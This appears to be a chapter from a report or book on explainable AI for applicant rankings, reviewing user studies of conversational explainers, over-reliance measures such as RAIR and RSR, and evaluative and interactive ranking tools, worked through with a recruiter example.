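Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi tested the Navigator online with the same credit model. Each participant saw either attributions or ICE curves, under one of three conditions. Some saw only the explanation and a brief note on what it shows. Others also had a chatbot that told them why the explanation couldn't answer a question but offered no replacement. The rest had the full Navigator. Each of the six groups had 51 to 54 people.

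All participants first looked at explanations for two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. The final test used two new applicants and no chatbot, so it measured what participants had learned about reading the explanation rather than whether they could look up an answer. Its ten questions covered the same topics as the interviews, plus whether a finding held for other applicants. Each question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was correct for six of the ten. The table shows how often participants chose it for those six.

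| Condition during practice | Attribution | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limit | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

All the differences between conditions are statistically significant. Without a chatbot, people with attributions did about as well as if they had chosen at random (about 28%). The full Navigator raised recognition by 37 percentage points for attributions and 44 for ICE curves. Compared with the chatbot that only explained the limit, the increases were 16 and 26 points.

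A person who distrusted everything and always chose "cannot tell" could also score well on these six questions, but would score worse on the other four, which the explanation could answer. For attributions, accuracy on those four instead rose from 67.6% to 79.2% with the simpler chatbot and to 80.4% with the Navigator. For ICE curves, the Navigator raised it by 13.4 points. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on these four questions, as expected, because both answered them in the same way.

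The published accuracies for all ten questions are less reliable. The paper reports 49.3% for people who saw only the attribution, but accuracies of 67.6% on four questions and 28.7% on the other six average to 44.3%.

The experiment may exaggerate the benefit of having a chatbot. Only the chatbot groups received instructions to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, with example questions, and some of their improvement may come from those instructions. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer because both groups received the same instructions. It provides good evidence that a replacement explanation helps people who have learned about the limit. But no group had a chatbot that offered the replacement without mentioning the limit, so the experiment can't show that the mention is necessary, and that claim still depends on the nine interviews.

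The benefit may also be smaller in everyday use. Participants had to ask at least ten questions in total and asked only slightly more on average, 11.4 with the simpler chatbot and 12.1 with the Navigator. A busy recruiter with no such requirement might ask none. The test also came straight after the practice, included no counterfactuals and required no decision about anyone's credit. Even after using the full Navigator, participants gave unsupported answers to more than a third of the questions that couldn't be answered from the explanation.

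### The same mistakes with a ranking

These explanations were all about one person's score, so applying the findings to rankings is an inference. Similar mistakes seem likely with rankings, and there are more ways to make them, because a candidate's position also depends on the other candidates.

As with Chloe's attribution, the signs in Ben's don't show what another point would do. Experience counts in his favour, while the test and references count slightly against him. But one more point on either the test or experience would put him first, and one more on references would put him level with Ana. A recruiter who relied on the signs might wrongly conclude that Ben would have to improve his test or references to move up, and that more experience wouldn't help.

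With a trained model, the recruiter might even get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose the firm's ranker had learned from hires for junior posts and lowered the score of anyone with an experience rating above 7. A recruiter who learned that Dev's 9 counted against him might assume that a 10 would help, but it would lower his score further.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as typical neural networks, no rule for reading SHAP attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the model's output, such as a score. The result also covers other methods whose contributions add up to the difference from a baseline and which, when a model simply adds up one term per feature, attribute each term separately. In a model with one feature, for example,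 the attribution is the candidate's score minus the average score, and this difference can be the same whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases from that point.

A weighted sum is an exception, because a user who also knows the averages can often work out how changing a value would affect the score. Ben's experience is 1.4 points above average and adds 0.42 to his score, so each point must add 0.3. His test result is exactly average and adds nothing, so the user can't work out how much a point on the test would add. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model with changed values, which can answer such questions better than many attribution methods. To show how a change would affect Ben's position, the explainer also has to rank everyone again.

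A reason that explains one pair may not explain the rest of the list. Ben ranks above Chloe because of his experience, but Ana ranks above Ben with two fewer points for experience, and Dev, who has the most experience, ranks fourth. In five of the ten possible pairs, the higher-ranked applicant has more experience; in four, less; and in one, the same amount.

ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues (2018), in *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System*, argued early on that neither an item's score nor comparisons of pairs are enough to explain a whole ranking. In their example, the feature that contributes most to the top item's score has a weight of 0.5 but can't fall below 0.6, and even at that value the item stays first. Another feature has a weight of only 0.3 but can fall to 0, which would cost the item first place.

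Generalising from one candidate to another is also risky. All nine interview participants assumed that Alex's ICE curves applied to other applicants. With the firm's formula, that assumption would be correct for scores but wrong for positions, as the extra test point for Dev and Eva showed.

Suppose the recruiter looks at the attribution of Ben's position, sees the −0.07 for his test, and asks whether it is safe to skip checking that result because it hardly counts. A scope-aware explainer should reply along these lines:

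> You can't tell that from this chart, which compares Ben's ratings with those of the other applicants. His test result is average, so it explains little of why he is second, but a mistake in it could still change his position. If the ranking is rerun with only that result changed, Ben falls to fourth and loses his interview with a 6 instead of a 7, and rises to first with an 8. The result is therefore worth checking, and you would need his test paper to do that.

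To give this reply, the explainer needs a function that ranks all the applicants again and a prepared entry on what people can't conclude from an attribution of an applicant's position. The Navigator's published entries cover only explanations of single scores, so the firm would have to write its own entry for rankings. The firm should also watch recruiters use the explanations, because they may make mistakes with rankings that could not have come up in the interviews about Alex's score.

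## Whether conversation helps users reject wrong advice

A recruiter can read an explanation correctly, know its limits and still accept a wrong recommendation. The Explanation Navigator taught people to recognise what they could not conclude from a chart, but nobody in that experiment had to overrule the model. Testing whether explanations help people reject wrong advice requires cases with known answers, a model that gets some of them wrong, and a record of what each person would have decided without the model's advice.

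### Counting good and bad changes of mind

Suppose two recruiters, Kim and Lee, judge whether 20 applicants meet a job's minimum requirements. Each decides alone, then sees a model's advice and makes a final decision. Someone later checks the documents to establish the right answers. The model is right about 14 applicants, and both recruiters are initially right about the same 13.

| First decision | Model's advice | Applicants | Kim right at the end | Lee right at the end |
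|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kim and Lee both finished with 14 right answers, no better than the model alone. Kim followed most of both the good and the bad advice. Lee rejected most of the bad advice but also missed much of the good.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a user switches to the right answer when the user was first wrong and the model was right. Kim's RAIR is 80% (4 out of 5 cases), and Lee's is 40%. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a user keeps the right answer when the user was first right and the model was wrong. Kim's RSR is 25%, and Lee's is 75%. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so it requires both numbers to be high. A low RSR is a sign of over-reliance, which means following advice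 when it is wrong.

Neither RAIR nor RSR covers the two applicants whom the recruiters and the model all misjudged. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists the eight possible combinations of right and wrong first decisions, advice and final decisions, and the two measures use only four of them. Omitting shared mistakes matters for oversight, because people are unlikely to question a mistake they have just made.

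Agreement with the model, trust and satisfaction are simpler measures, but worse ones. Kim's final decisions agree with the model on 18 applicants and Lee's on 14, which doesn't show who is the better overseer. Agreeing 18 times would be ideal if the model were right about exactly those 18. Trust is an attitude that people report in a questionnaire, and Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, point out that someone may greatly trust a system simply because it agrees with them. Satisfaction has the same weakness, since Kim may like a chat that saves her time even if its advice is bad.

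### Ten loans and five interfaces

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used these measures to compare dialogue with a dashboard that showed the same kinds of explanation without conversation. The researchers recruited 306 people online to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, based on eleven facts such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants decided alone, saw the model's advice, and could then change their answer. They earned a small bonus for each correct final decision.

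The researchers chose the loans so that the model was right about seven and wrong about three. It rejected two creditworthy applicants and approved one who was not creditworthy, and its confidence was high in two of these three cases. In a pilot, 20 people judged about 60% of the loans correctly without advice, so the model's advice, which was 70% accurate, could help participants who followed it selectively.

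One group saw only the advice. The other four could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing an applicant's details and rerunning the model. The first of these four groups opened the explanations from tabs on a dashboard. The second used a dialogue with buttons and menus. The third used an "evaluative" dialogue, which worked the same way but also highlighted the three features the participant had named as most important and showed how the model treated them. The fourth typed questions to GPT-4, which could run the explanation methods and put their results into words.

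| Group | Accuracy | Agreement with advice | RAIR | RSR | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Menu dialogue | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Evaluative dialogue | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| Language model | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. On average, every group scored below 0.70, the accuracy of always accepting the model's advice.

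The groups had similar accuracy but used the advice very differently. Those who saw only the advice kept, on average, 57% of their correct answers that the model contradicted. Every group with explanations kept significantly fewer, and the language-model group kept only 11%. But the menu group switched to correct advice significantly more often than the group without explanations. As in Kim's case, the gains from following good advice and the losses from following bad advice largely cancelled out.

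Most of the fall in RSR occurred with the dashboard, which involved no conversation. Average RSR was slightly lower with the menu and evaluative dialogues than with the dashboard, but not significantly. It was significantly lower with the language model than with the dashboard, but not significantly lower than with the other two dialogues. The experiment gives good evidence that explanations made people abandon right answers, and some evidence that a language model made this worse than a dashboard did. It doesn't show that dialogue in general is worse than a dashboard.

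Each participant saw three wrong recommendations and so had at most three chances to keep a right answer. This makes individual scores very coarse, and only the group averages mean much. He and colleagues also added the language-model group later, outside their preregistered plan, so its participants weren't randomly assigned alongside the others. Some of the difference between groups could therefore come from who happened to take part.

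### Did conversation improve understanding and trust?

He and colleagues' tests give little support to the claims in their abstract that the conversational interface can lead to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard.

He and colleagues measured perceived understanding with a questionnaire, and the dashboard, menu and evaluative groups did not differ significantly. For a more objective measure, they compared the three features each participant named as most important with SHAP's feature ranking. The language-model group did significantly worse than all three other groups with explanations. They concluded that the results did not support their hypothesis about better understanding.

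This objective measure is also imperfect because participants named the features that had influenced their own decision, and someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it could name different ones. A high score therefore reflects both knowing which features the model used and being willing to use them.

The researchers measured trust on three scales. Only the scale for how understandable and predictable the system seemed showed a significant effect, and there the group without explanations differed from those with the dashboard or either of the two scripted dialogues. Trust did not differ significantly between the dashboard and any dialogue. He and colleagues count this as partial support for their hypothesis because the scripted dialogues had slightly higher averages on that scale, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

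The language-model group's average trust was slightly lower than the dashboard group's on all three scales, though not significantly. A firm that relied on the trust questionnaire would not have noticed that the language-model group gave up more correct answers than any other group.

Participants who trusted the system more or found the explanations more useful tended to have a lower RSR. The correlations were modest, at −0.20 for general trust and −0.30 for usefulness. They don't establish cause, because someone inclined to accept advice might rate everything about it more highly. But they are a good reason not to treat favourable ratings of an explainer as a sign that it supports oversight.

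### The illusion of explanatory depth

He et al. suggest that explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the model, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. People may feel sure they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Similarly, a participant who has read that income and credit history mattered may feel able to judge the advice without knowing how the model combines these factors or when it goes wrong. A fluent reply from a language model could strengthen that feeling.

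The idea is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because the researchers did not measure the illusion. They could have asked participants to rate their understanding, explain in their own words how the model would treat a new applicant, and then rate their understanding again. A large drop in the second rating would be evidence that participants had overestimated their understanding. The existing data can't show this even indirectly for the language-model group, because the reported test of perceived understanding excluded it.

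The objective measure of understanding had almost the same negative correlation with RSR as perceived understanding did (−0.297 and −0.293). This also fits the idea poorly, because if false confidence were the problem, people who really knew which features mattered should have been better at keeping their right answers. The objective measure may be negatively correlated because it partly reflects agreement with the model, but then it can't serve as evidence for the illusion either.

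A simpler explanation is that the attributions and decision paths gave reasons for the model's prediction whether it was right or wrong, so people who read more of them saw more reasons to accept it. This could persuade someone who had no illusion about how the model worked. Another simple explanation is fatigue. The researchers had set the basic payment for 30 minutes of work, but the language-model group spent 62 minutes on average, and by the eighth loan they may have accepted the advice because it was easier.

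The groups also saw different explanations. Participants with the scripted dialogues looked at charts of a feature's general effect about 14 times each on average, while those with the language model did so fewer than four times and used attributions and counterfactuals more. About 40% of the 1,946 questions typed to the language model followed the suggested wording, and some were requests for its opinion on whether the applicant was creditworthy. Such an opinion could act as a second piece of advice, although the language model could base it only on the first model's output and explanations. To separate these causes, researchers would have to hold the explanations constant and vary only the wording or the chance to ask questions.

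### A replication that is not independent

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to confirm the result in a different setting. It describes an experiment in which 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning checked 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detection model was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the model's verdict, another had a dashboard, and the third could question a Llama language model. The reported RSR was 0.57 without explanations, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chat. Accuracy was 0.62, 0.74 and 0.71 respectively.

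For agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR, every average and standard deviation matches, to two decimal places, the value He and colleagues reported for the corresponding group. All five test statistics are also identical, although the earlier tests compared five groups with 306 people and these compared three groups with 57. Only two of the accuracy averages differ, yet the test statistic for accuracy is the same.

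Different people doing a different task would not produce this match by chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. Until the researchers do, the table can't count as independent evidence that chat makes over-reliance worse. The questionnaire results have no such match and slightly favour the chat, for example by 4.10 to 3.90 on the usefulness of the explanations. But the groups had only about 19 people each, and the paper reports no significance tests for these ratings.

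### Learning where a model goes wrong

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) found that people can do better than a flawed model. Their 42 participants predicted how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour, from facts such as the weather, season and time of day. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as more rentals in high winds.

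All participants saw the model's prediction and charts of how each feature contributed to it. The model predicted half of the 16 practice cases badly, and participants learned the true number of rentals after each case. During practice, one group could question a chatbot about the charts, and the other could read fixed questions and answers that covered the same topics. Both groups then made predictions for new cases without this help or feedback, for a bonus of up to £8.

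On the new cases, participants' predictions were off by 99.31 rentals on average, compared with 120.56 for the model, a clear improvement. The type of help made no significant difference to any of the three outcomes:

| Outcome | Chatbot | Written guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in rentals (lower is better) | 100.73 | 97.87 |
| Questions about how the model works, share correct | 0.50 | 0.47 |
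| Questions about where the model fails, share correct | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Guessing would have scored 0.20 on the questions about how the model works and 0.17 on those about where it fails. Participants had therefore learned something about the model, but most could not say where it made large errors, even though their predictions were better than the model's.

The test published by Kruschel and colleagues implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups from roughly 10 rentals in the chatbot's favour to 15 in favour of the written guidance. Participants beat the model by only 21 rentals in total, so the results are still compatible with a chatbot advantage of nearly half that gain. Kruschel and colleagues suggest that the difference is so small that a much larger sample would not change the result substantially, but the interval is too wide to establish that.

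The study also had no group without assistance, so the improvement could have come from the feedback, the charts or common sense about when people ride bicycles, rather than from either kind of help. The researchers plan a full study that includes such a group and varies the charts and the feedback separately.

The experiment probably made errors easier to catch than the loan study did. Kruschel and colleagues told participants that the model was imperfect and showed them many of its failures. Most people also know that strong wind discourages cycling, whereas few could spot a bad loan recommendation from eleven facts. Recruiting is more like the loan study, because recruiters rarely learn whether a rejected applicant would have done well.

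### What people do with an explanation

An explanation can't help people catch errors if they barely read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They first decided alone, then saw advice from a system that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, presented as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

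Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those shown it did not follow it. The researchers later judged the instruction too well hidden. It also appeared in an easy case where the advice matched everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. Even so, the result shows that most participants did not read every explanation in full.

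Accuracy still rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, slightly below the system's own 73%. These figures include the group without explanations, so the gain can't be credited to the explanations. People were also no more accurate when they took longer, but they may have taken longer over difficult cases, so this doesn't show that reading didn't help.

The time data are most useful for the errors that RAIR and RSR leave out, in which the person and the model make the same mistake. When the advice matched their first choice, participants took a little over half as long to make the final decision. They then switched to the opposite answer in only 0.68% of all cases. So when people share the model's mistake, they give the explanation little attention, although that is when they most need it.

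Conversation lets people pursue a doubt, but that may not be enough for them to reject wrong advice. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a GPT-4 chatbot's replies and recorded how 77 people used it to summarise an article, plan a trip and rank items by their importance for survival, for instance on the moon. People who let few errors into their final answers tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had verified a reply. Those who accepted many errors often copied whole passages. Some of them hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the wrong information.

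The recruiter who doubts Ben's position and asks the chatbot about it could also end up accepting wrong advice if the reply only restates the first answer confidently. The study had no dashboard group, and it links behaviour to over-reliance without showing that one caused the other. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and warned that their pay might fall if they didn't take the task seriously, which may have increased their reliance on the chatbot.

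### The wider evidence on explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on tasks where people choose between fixed options, such as approving or rejecting a loan. In a comparison of 4,589 participants, those who received advice with explanations performed better on average than those who worked unaided. But in a second comparison, of 7,706 participants, explanations added little to the effect of the advice alone.

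Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because studies with a greater risk of bias reported larger improvements. The type of explanation (attribution, counterfactual or similar examples) made no significant difference. The analysis covers overall performance, so it can't show how often people kept a right answer when given wrong advice. A small average gain is consistent with the loan study, where explanations helped in some cases and did harm in others.

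In the studies by Slack and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, and in the Explanation Navigator experiment, conversation clearly helped only with other tasks, such as finding facts about a model or comparing classifiers. These abilities are useful for overseeing a model and may be necessary in some jobs. But participants in the loan study also had access to facts about the model, and the extra information didn't stop them from giving up right answers.

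In the review by Raees and Papangelis, attributions and examples generally had no effect on appropriate reliance. The approaches with positive results included second opinions and cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept advice. Fok and Weld's argument about verification may explain why attributions had so little effect.

### From loans to a list

None of these experiments asked people to oversee an explained ranking of candidates. The survival task comes closest, but participants did the ranking themselves with a chatbot's help. Experts can also agree on a reference answer for that task more easily than recruiters can agree on the best applicant.

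People probably also accept rankings more readily when they come with reasons, since this tendency doesn't seem to depend on the advice being a single yes or no. For the same reason, they probably pay little attention to rankings they already agree with, so errors below the cutoff could go unnoticed. A recruiter who finds Ana and Ben convincing has no particular reason to ask about Chloe, who is below the cutoff, and an explanation of why Ben ranked second won't provide one.

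The rates measured in these experiments don't show how well recruiters would catch a ranker's errors. Participants in the loan study judged strangers' credit for a few pence per right answer, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people without special expertise in the task. A recruiter knows more about the job and has more to lose from a bad choice, but may also have hundreds of files to get through. The experiments were also designed so that the models were wrong in about a quarter to a third of cases. If a ranker makes serious errors less often, recruiters will get less practice at catching them.

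RSR is hard to apply to a ranking because it requires the user to make a first decision without advice. A recruiter who opens an ordered list has already seen the advice, so they have no independent right answer to keep. RSR also requires a right answer, and only some faults in a ranking, such as a misread CV, can be checked against one.

If Ben's 8 for experience should be a 7, he belongs in fourth place. The faulty list still orders eight of the ten pairs correctly, but it gives one of the two interviews to the wrong person. An experiment that measured how often recruiters agreed with the list on pairs could therefore show a high rate of correct decisions while missing the error that matters.

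The limited number of interviews adds another complication, which the loan study did not have. A recruiter who rejects Ben has to choose someone else, and learning that Ben's rating is wrong doesn't show whether Chloe or Dev should replace him. If the recruiter first chose Ana and Chloe, then replaced Chloe with Ben after reading the explanation, a count of individual decisions would record two lost right answers for one change of mind. Researchers would do better to count whole shortlists.

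A direct test would put an error like this into a realistic list, have recruiters choose whom to interview, and record how many of them correct it. Some would get only the list, others would also get a dashboard or a chatbot, and all could open the CVs. The test would also need lists without errors, because a recruiter who rearranged every list would correct the planted error but make the error-free lists worse.

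## Setting the user's own judgment against the ranking

A recruiter who compares the applicants before opening the ranked list can check the list against their own judgment. If they put Chloe above Ben and the ranker does the opposite, they have a reason to look at both files again. An explanation of Ben's position might not have prompted them to do that. Several designs try to bring out such disagreements by making users form their own view instead of only asking about the model's ranking.

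### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice. The interface can ask for their own decision first, delay the advice, or show it only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that such features reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations alone did. It also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it, so users may dislike the version that helps them most. The features mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, roughly those who enjoy thinking hard. A recruiter who doesn't enjoy it may rush through their own initial decision to reach the ranking.

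Later evidence is mixed. The review by Raees and Papangelis includes positive results. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, however, everyone also decided alone first, and the groups with explanations still abandoned most of the correct answers that the model contradicted. A first decision gives people something to compare with the advice but doesn't show them which is right, and the explanations participants then read mostly supported the model's answer.

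### Evidence for and against each option

Evaluative decision support is meant to correct this imbalance. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (Miller, 2023) proposes that software help people examine their own hypotheses instead of giving them recommendations. The recruiter might start with "Chloe would do this job well", and the software would present the evidence for and against that, then do the same for Ben, without recommending either.

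One way to measure such evidence compares how probable a fact is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight of evidence = log [ P(fact | hypothesis) / P(fact | not hypothesis) ]

Suppose 60% of the firm's successful employees had an experience rating of at least 8 when they applied, compared with 30% of the unsuccessful ones. Ben's 8 then counts in his favour, with a weight of log 2. A fact equally common in both groups has a weight of 0, and one more common among unsuccessful employees counts against him. Calculating these weights requires records of how employees performed, which few firms have.

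*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a design based on this measure. Its users decided more accurately and relied less on the system than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. Under-reliance, the failure to use good advice, was slightly higher than with recommendations. The "evaluative" dialogue in the loan experiment had no such success, but it didn't test the same idea because it still gave users the model's recommendation.

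The idea is harder to apply to a ranking because the order is itself a recommendation. A recruiter who reads balanced evidence about Ben and Chloe beside the numbers 2 and 3 already knows who ranked higher. A stricter design would list the applicants alphabetically and reveal their positions only after the recruiter had chosen.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) instead accepts that evaluative systems may rank hypotheses and proposes principles for doing so. Small changes in the evidence or its weights should not cause large or counterintuitive reversals, the system should explain why one hypothesis ranks above another as well as the overall order, and users should be able to challenge the result. The paper leaves open whether existing methods for weighing arguments produce stable enough rankings. Even a small reversal can have serious consequences. In the firm's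 formula, shifting a little weight from experience to the test moves Ben by only one place, but he loses the interview as a result.

### Comparing the candidates at the cutoff

*Evaluative Item-Contrastive Explanations in Rankings* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2023) adapts Miller's proposal to ranked candidates. "Item-contrastive explanation" is the paper's term for a pairwise explanation, and the evaluative version always gives the lower candidate's advantages as well as the higher candidate's. The researchers fear that giving reasons only for the higher candidate would strengthen position bias, the tendency to examine and choose items near the top even when the ranking is unreliable.

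In their example, the manager first compares the two candidates on either side of the cutoff, then moves on to other pairs. At the firm, the first pair would be Ben and Chloe. The software starts with the pairwise explanation of their scores, in which experience contributes 0.6 in Ben's favour and the test contributes 0.5 in Chloe's. It then sorts the contributions by size, regardless of which candidate they favour, and selects which ones to show.

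Selecting features this way can make the explanation one-sided. Suppose the firm shows only enough features to cover half of the total. The sizes of the two contributions add up to 1.1, and experience alone accounts for 55% of that, so the recruiter would read about Ben's advantage but not Chloe's. Castelnovo and colleagues suggest a mixed rule that also includes a minimum number of advantages for each candidate.

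Subtracting one candidate's contributions from the other's is an obvious way to compare them under a weighted sum. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) gives a more general reason to subtract, which applies to networks of arguments that support or attack a conclusion. It proves that subtraction is the only method whose results reverse sign when the two sides swap places, add up from one comparison to the next, and agree with a plausible explanation of each side alone. Because the results add up, the comparisons of Ana with Ben and of Ben with Chloe together give the comparison of Ana with Chloe, so four calculations would cover all ten pairs among five applicants. The paper leaves user studies and an extension to rankings for future work.

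Castelnovo and colleagues demonstrate their method on records of 215 students at an Indian university, 148 of whom had found jobs. They trained a logistic regression on 65% of the records and used it to rank the remaining students by their predicted chance of finding a job. The top five would get interviews. The fifth-ranked student had better school marks, while the sixth had work experience and a slightly better degree result. The sample text describes both as qualified, states who ranks higher, lists each student's advantages and tells managers that they can change the order. It avoids numbers and evaluative words such as "good" or "solid".

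Leaving out numbers makes the text easier to read but hides how close the two students are. Their predicted chances were 99.4% and 98.7%. The accompanying charts show the students' marks and each feature's contribution as a percentage of the gap, so they would look much the same if the gap were ten times as large. A manager should see the two scores as well.

No users took part in the demonstration, so it can't show whether the format reduces position bias. But it usefully distinguishes disagreeing with the reasons for an order from disagreeing with the order itself. One recruiter may accept the reasons for Ben's lead and still move Chloe up because of something the model doesn't include. Another may think experience counts for too much but still want Ben second. The second recruiter's objection is a reason to revise the formula, but it wouldn't show in the interview list, so the firm should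 record both kinds of disagreement.

### Letting the order and the formula conflict

In Castelnovo and colleagues' method, users respond to an order that the model has already produced, while other tools let them create their own. *RankASco* (Schmid, Cibulski and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which users set how many points each value earns and how much each attribute counts, and these settings determine the order. In Podium, a tool by Wall, Das and colleagues, users instead put some of the rows in order, and the tool fits the weights to that order. *Recent Research Advances on Interactive Machine Learning* (2018) explains that this approach may suit large datasets, where people can find it hard to specify the weights themselves.

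*Interactive Explainable Ranking* (2026), by Chao Zhang and Abe Davis of Cornell University, presents a tool that lets users edit a ranking's order, criteria and weights independently, so the order doesn't have to match the weights. The tool shows where the user's order conflicts with the one that the criteria and weights would produce, and the user decides what to change. Users build the order by placing one item at a time. An AI model or an optimisation method can propose where the next item belongs, but a person checks every placement.

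Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial que detecta contradicciones entre lo que las personas dicen* (2026) gives the example of someone choosing a car by price, reliability and fuel economy. If the buyer keeps choosing red cars in direct comparisons, perhaps without noticing, the tool can suggest adding colour as a criterion.

Zhang and Davis tested the tool in a within-subjects study, in which the same people used both it and a traditional ranking tool. They wanted to know how usable the tool was and whether it helped people produce more consistent, explainable rankings. They calculated statistical significance but do not claim the results are conclusive, because the sample was small.

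In one of two case studies, four people ranked short films and, according to Infobae, felt the tool helped them move from emotional reactions to judgments based on stated criteria. In the other, four teaching assistants assessed ten student projects from an earlier computer graphics course. Their scores were consistent with one another and matched the original grades.

The match with earlier grades is weak evidence that the new scores are right if those grades were unreliable. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the project began because even trained assistants could not grade hundreds of student projects consistently. The agreement among the assistants is more encouraging, but it comes from only four people and ten projects. In both case studies, people built their own rankings rather than checking a model's, so the results don't show whether the tool would help a recruiter catch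 a mistake in a model's ranking.

### Chloe above Ben

Suppose the recruiter reads the five files without seeing the scores and orders the applicants Ana, Chloe, Ben, Dev and Eva. Only one of the ten pairs differs from the ranker's order, but that difference changes who gets an interview. The conflict has at least four possible causes, and a different question helps identify each.

| Possible cause | Question for the recruiter | Answer that points to this cause |
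|---|---|---|
| Data error | After rereading both CVs, would you give the same ratings? | No, Ben's experience deserves a 7 |
| Wrong weight | If you knew only the ratings, would you take one more point on the test over two more for experience? | Yes, for any two applicants |
| Missing criterion | What matters for this job that no rating covers, and how do all five compare on it? | Work with clients, where Chloe is stronger than Ben |
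| Recruiter's bias | Do you still prefer Chloe with names and personal details hidden? | No |

The recruiter should first check whether the data are right, because the documents can often settle that. If Ben's experience deserves a 7, he falls behind Chloe and the ranking no longer conflicts with the recruiter's judgment.

If the ratings are right, different weights might explain the recruiter's order. Chloe is one point ahead of Ben on the test and two behind on experience, so she passes him only if the test counts more than twice as much as experience. The recruiter may well believe it should. But suppose they had also placed Dev above Ben. Dev is one point ahead of Ben on experience and one behind on the test, so he passes Ben only if experience counts more than the test. No set of positive weights allows both. Something other than the weights must explain at least one of the choices,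 and Ben's file is the obvious place to look, since he loses both comparisons.

A criterion added to the ranking has to apply to every applicant. Suppose the firm rates all five applicants on client work, giving Chloe a 7, Dev an 8 and the others a 5. It gives the new criterion a weight of 0.1 and reduces each of the other weights by 10%. Ana now scores 7.07, Dev 7.01, Chloe 7.00 and Ben 6.89. Chloe has passed Ben, as the recruiter wanted, but Dev gets the second interview. If the recruiter then decides that client work is less important, it was probably not their real reason for preferring Chloe.

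Bias is the hardest cause to identify, because it can look like a missing criterion. Adding colour to the criteria for cars does no harm, but if a recruiter keeps choosing men, or graduates of one university, adding that pattern to the formula would apply the bias to every future applicant. The firm first has to establish whether the job requires the attribute, which it can't learn from the recruiter's past choices. Hiding names removes only some of the clues to a person's sex or background, since a hobby or a gap in employment can also suggest them.

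### The cost of a second opinion

A recruiter can order five applicants in at most eight comparisons by inserting them one at a time and starting each search in the middle of the list. Ordering 100 applicants this way could take up to 573 comparisons, or more than nine hours at a minute each. If software proposed the correct place every time, the recruiter would need only two comparisons per applicant, with the neighbours above and below, or about three hours in total. But if the ranker made the proposals, the recruiter would again be accepting or rejecting its advice and would no longer have an independent order.

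Miller accepts that recommendations may still be the best support for decisions at scale. A firm with hundreds of applicants could let the ranker narrow the list and have the recruiter independently order a dozen applicants, which takes at most 33 comparisons. Most of the dozen should come from around the cutoff, with a few chosen at random from further down, because otherwise the recruiter would never see someone the ranker had placed far too low.

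Even people who check an AI's work closely at first may check less over time. In the ABA Journal, law professor Schwarcz advises colleagues to grade on their own first and then use AI to look for discrepancies. Another professor, Graves, has AI grade first. He initially redid most of its grading but is now comfortable with spot checks.

Comparing the ranking with the recruiter's own order would be pointless if that order were no better than chance. Inzlicht (2026), who had to make a shortlist from 200 job applications without AI, writes that his mood and a file's place in the pile skew his judgments. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, Posner argues that an exam has a range of reasonable grades rather than a single objective one. In the study he discusses, AI and human grades sometimes agreed almost as closely as the grades from the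 same professor marking the exams twice.

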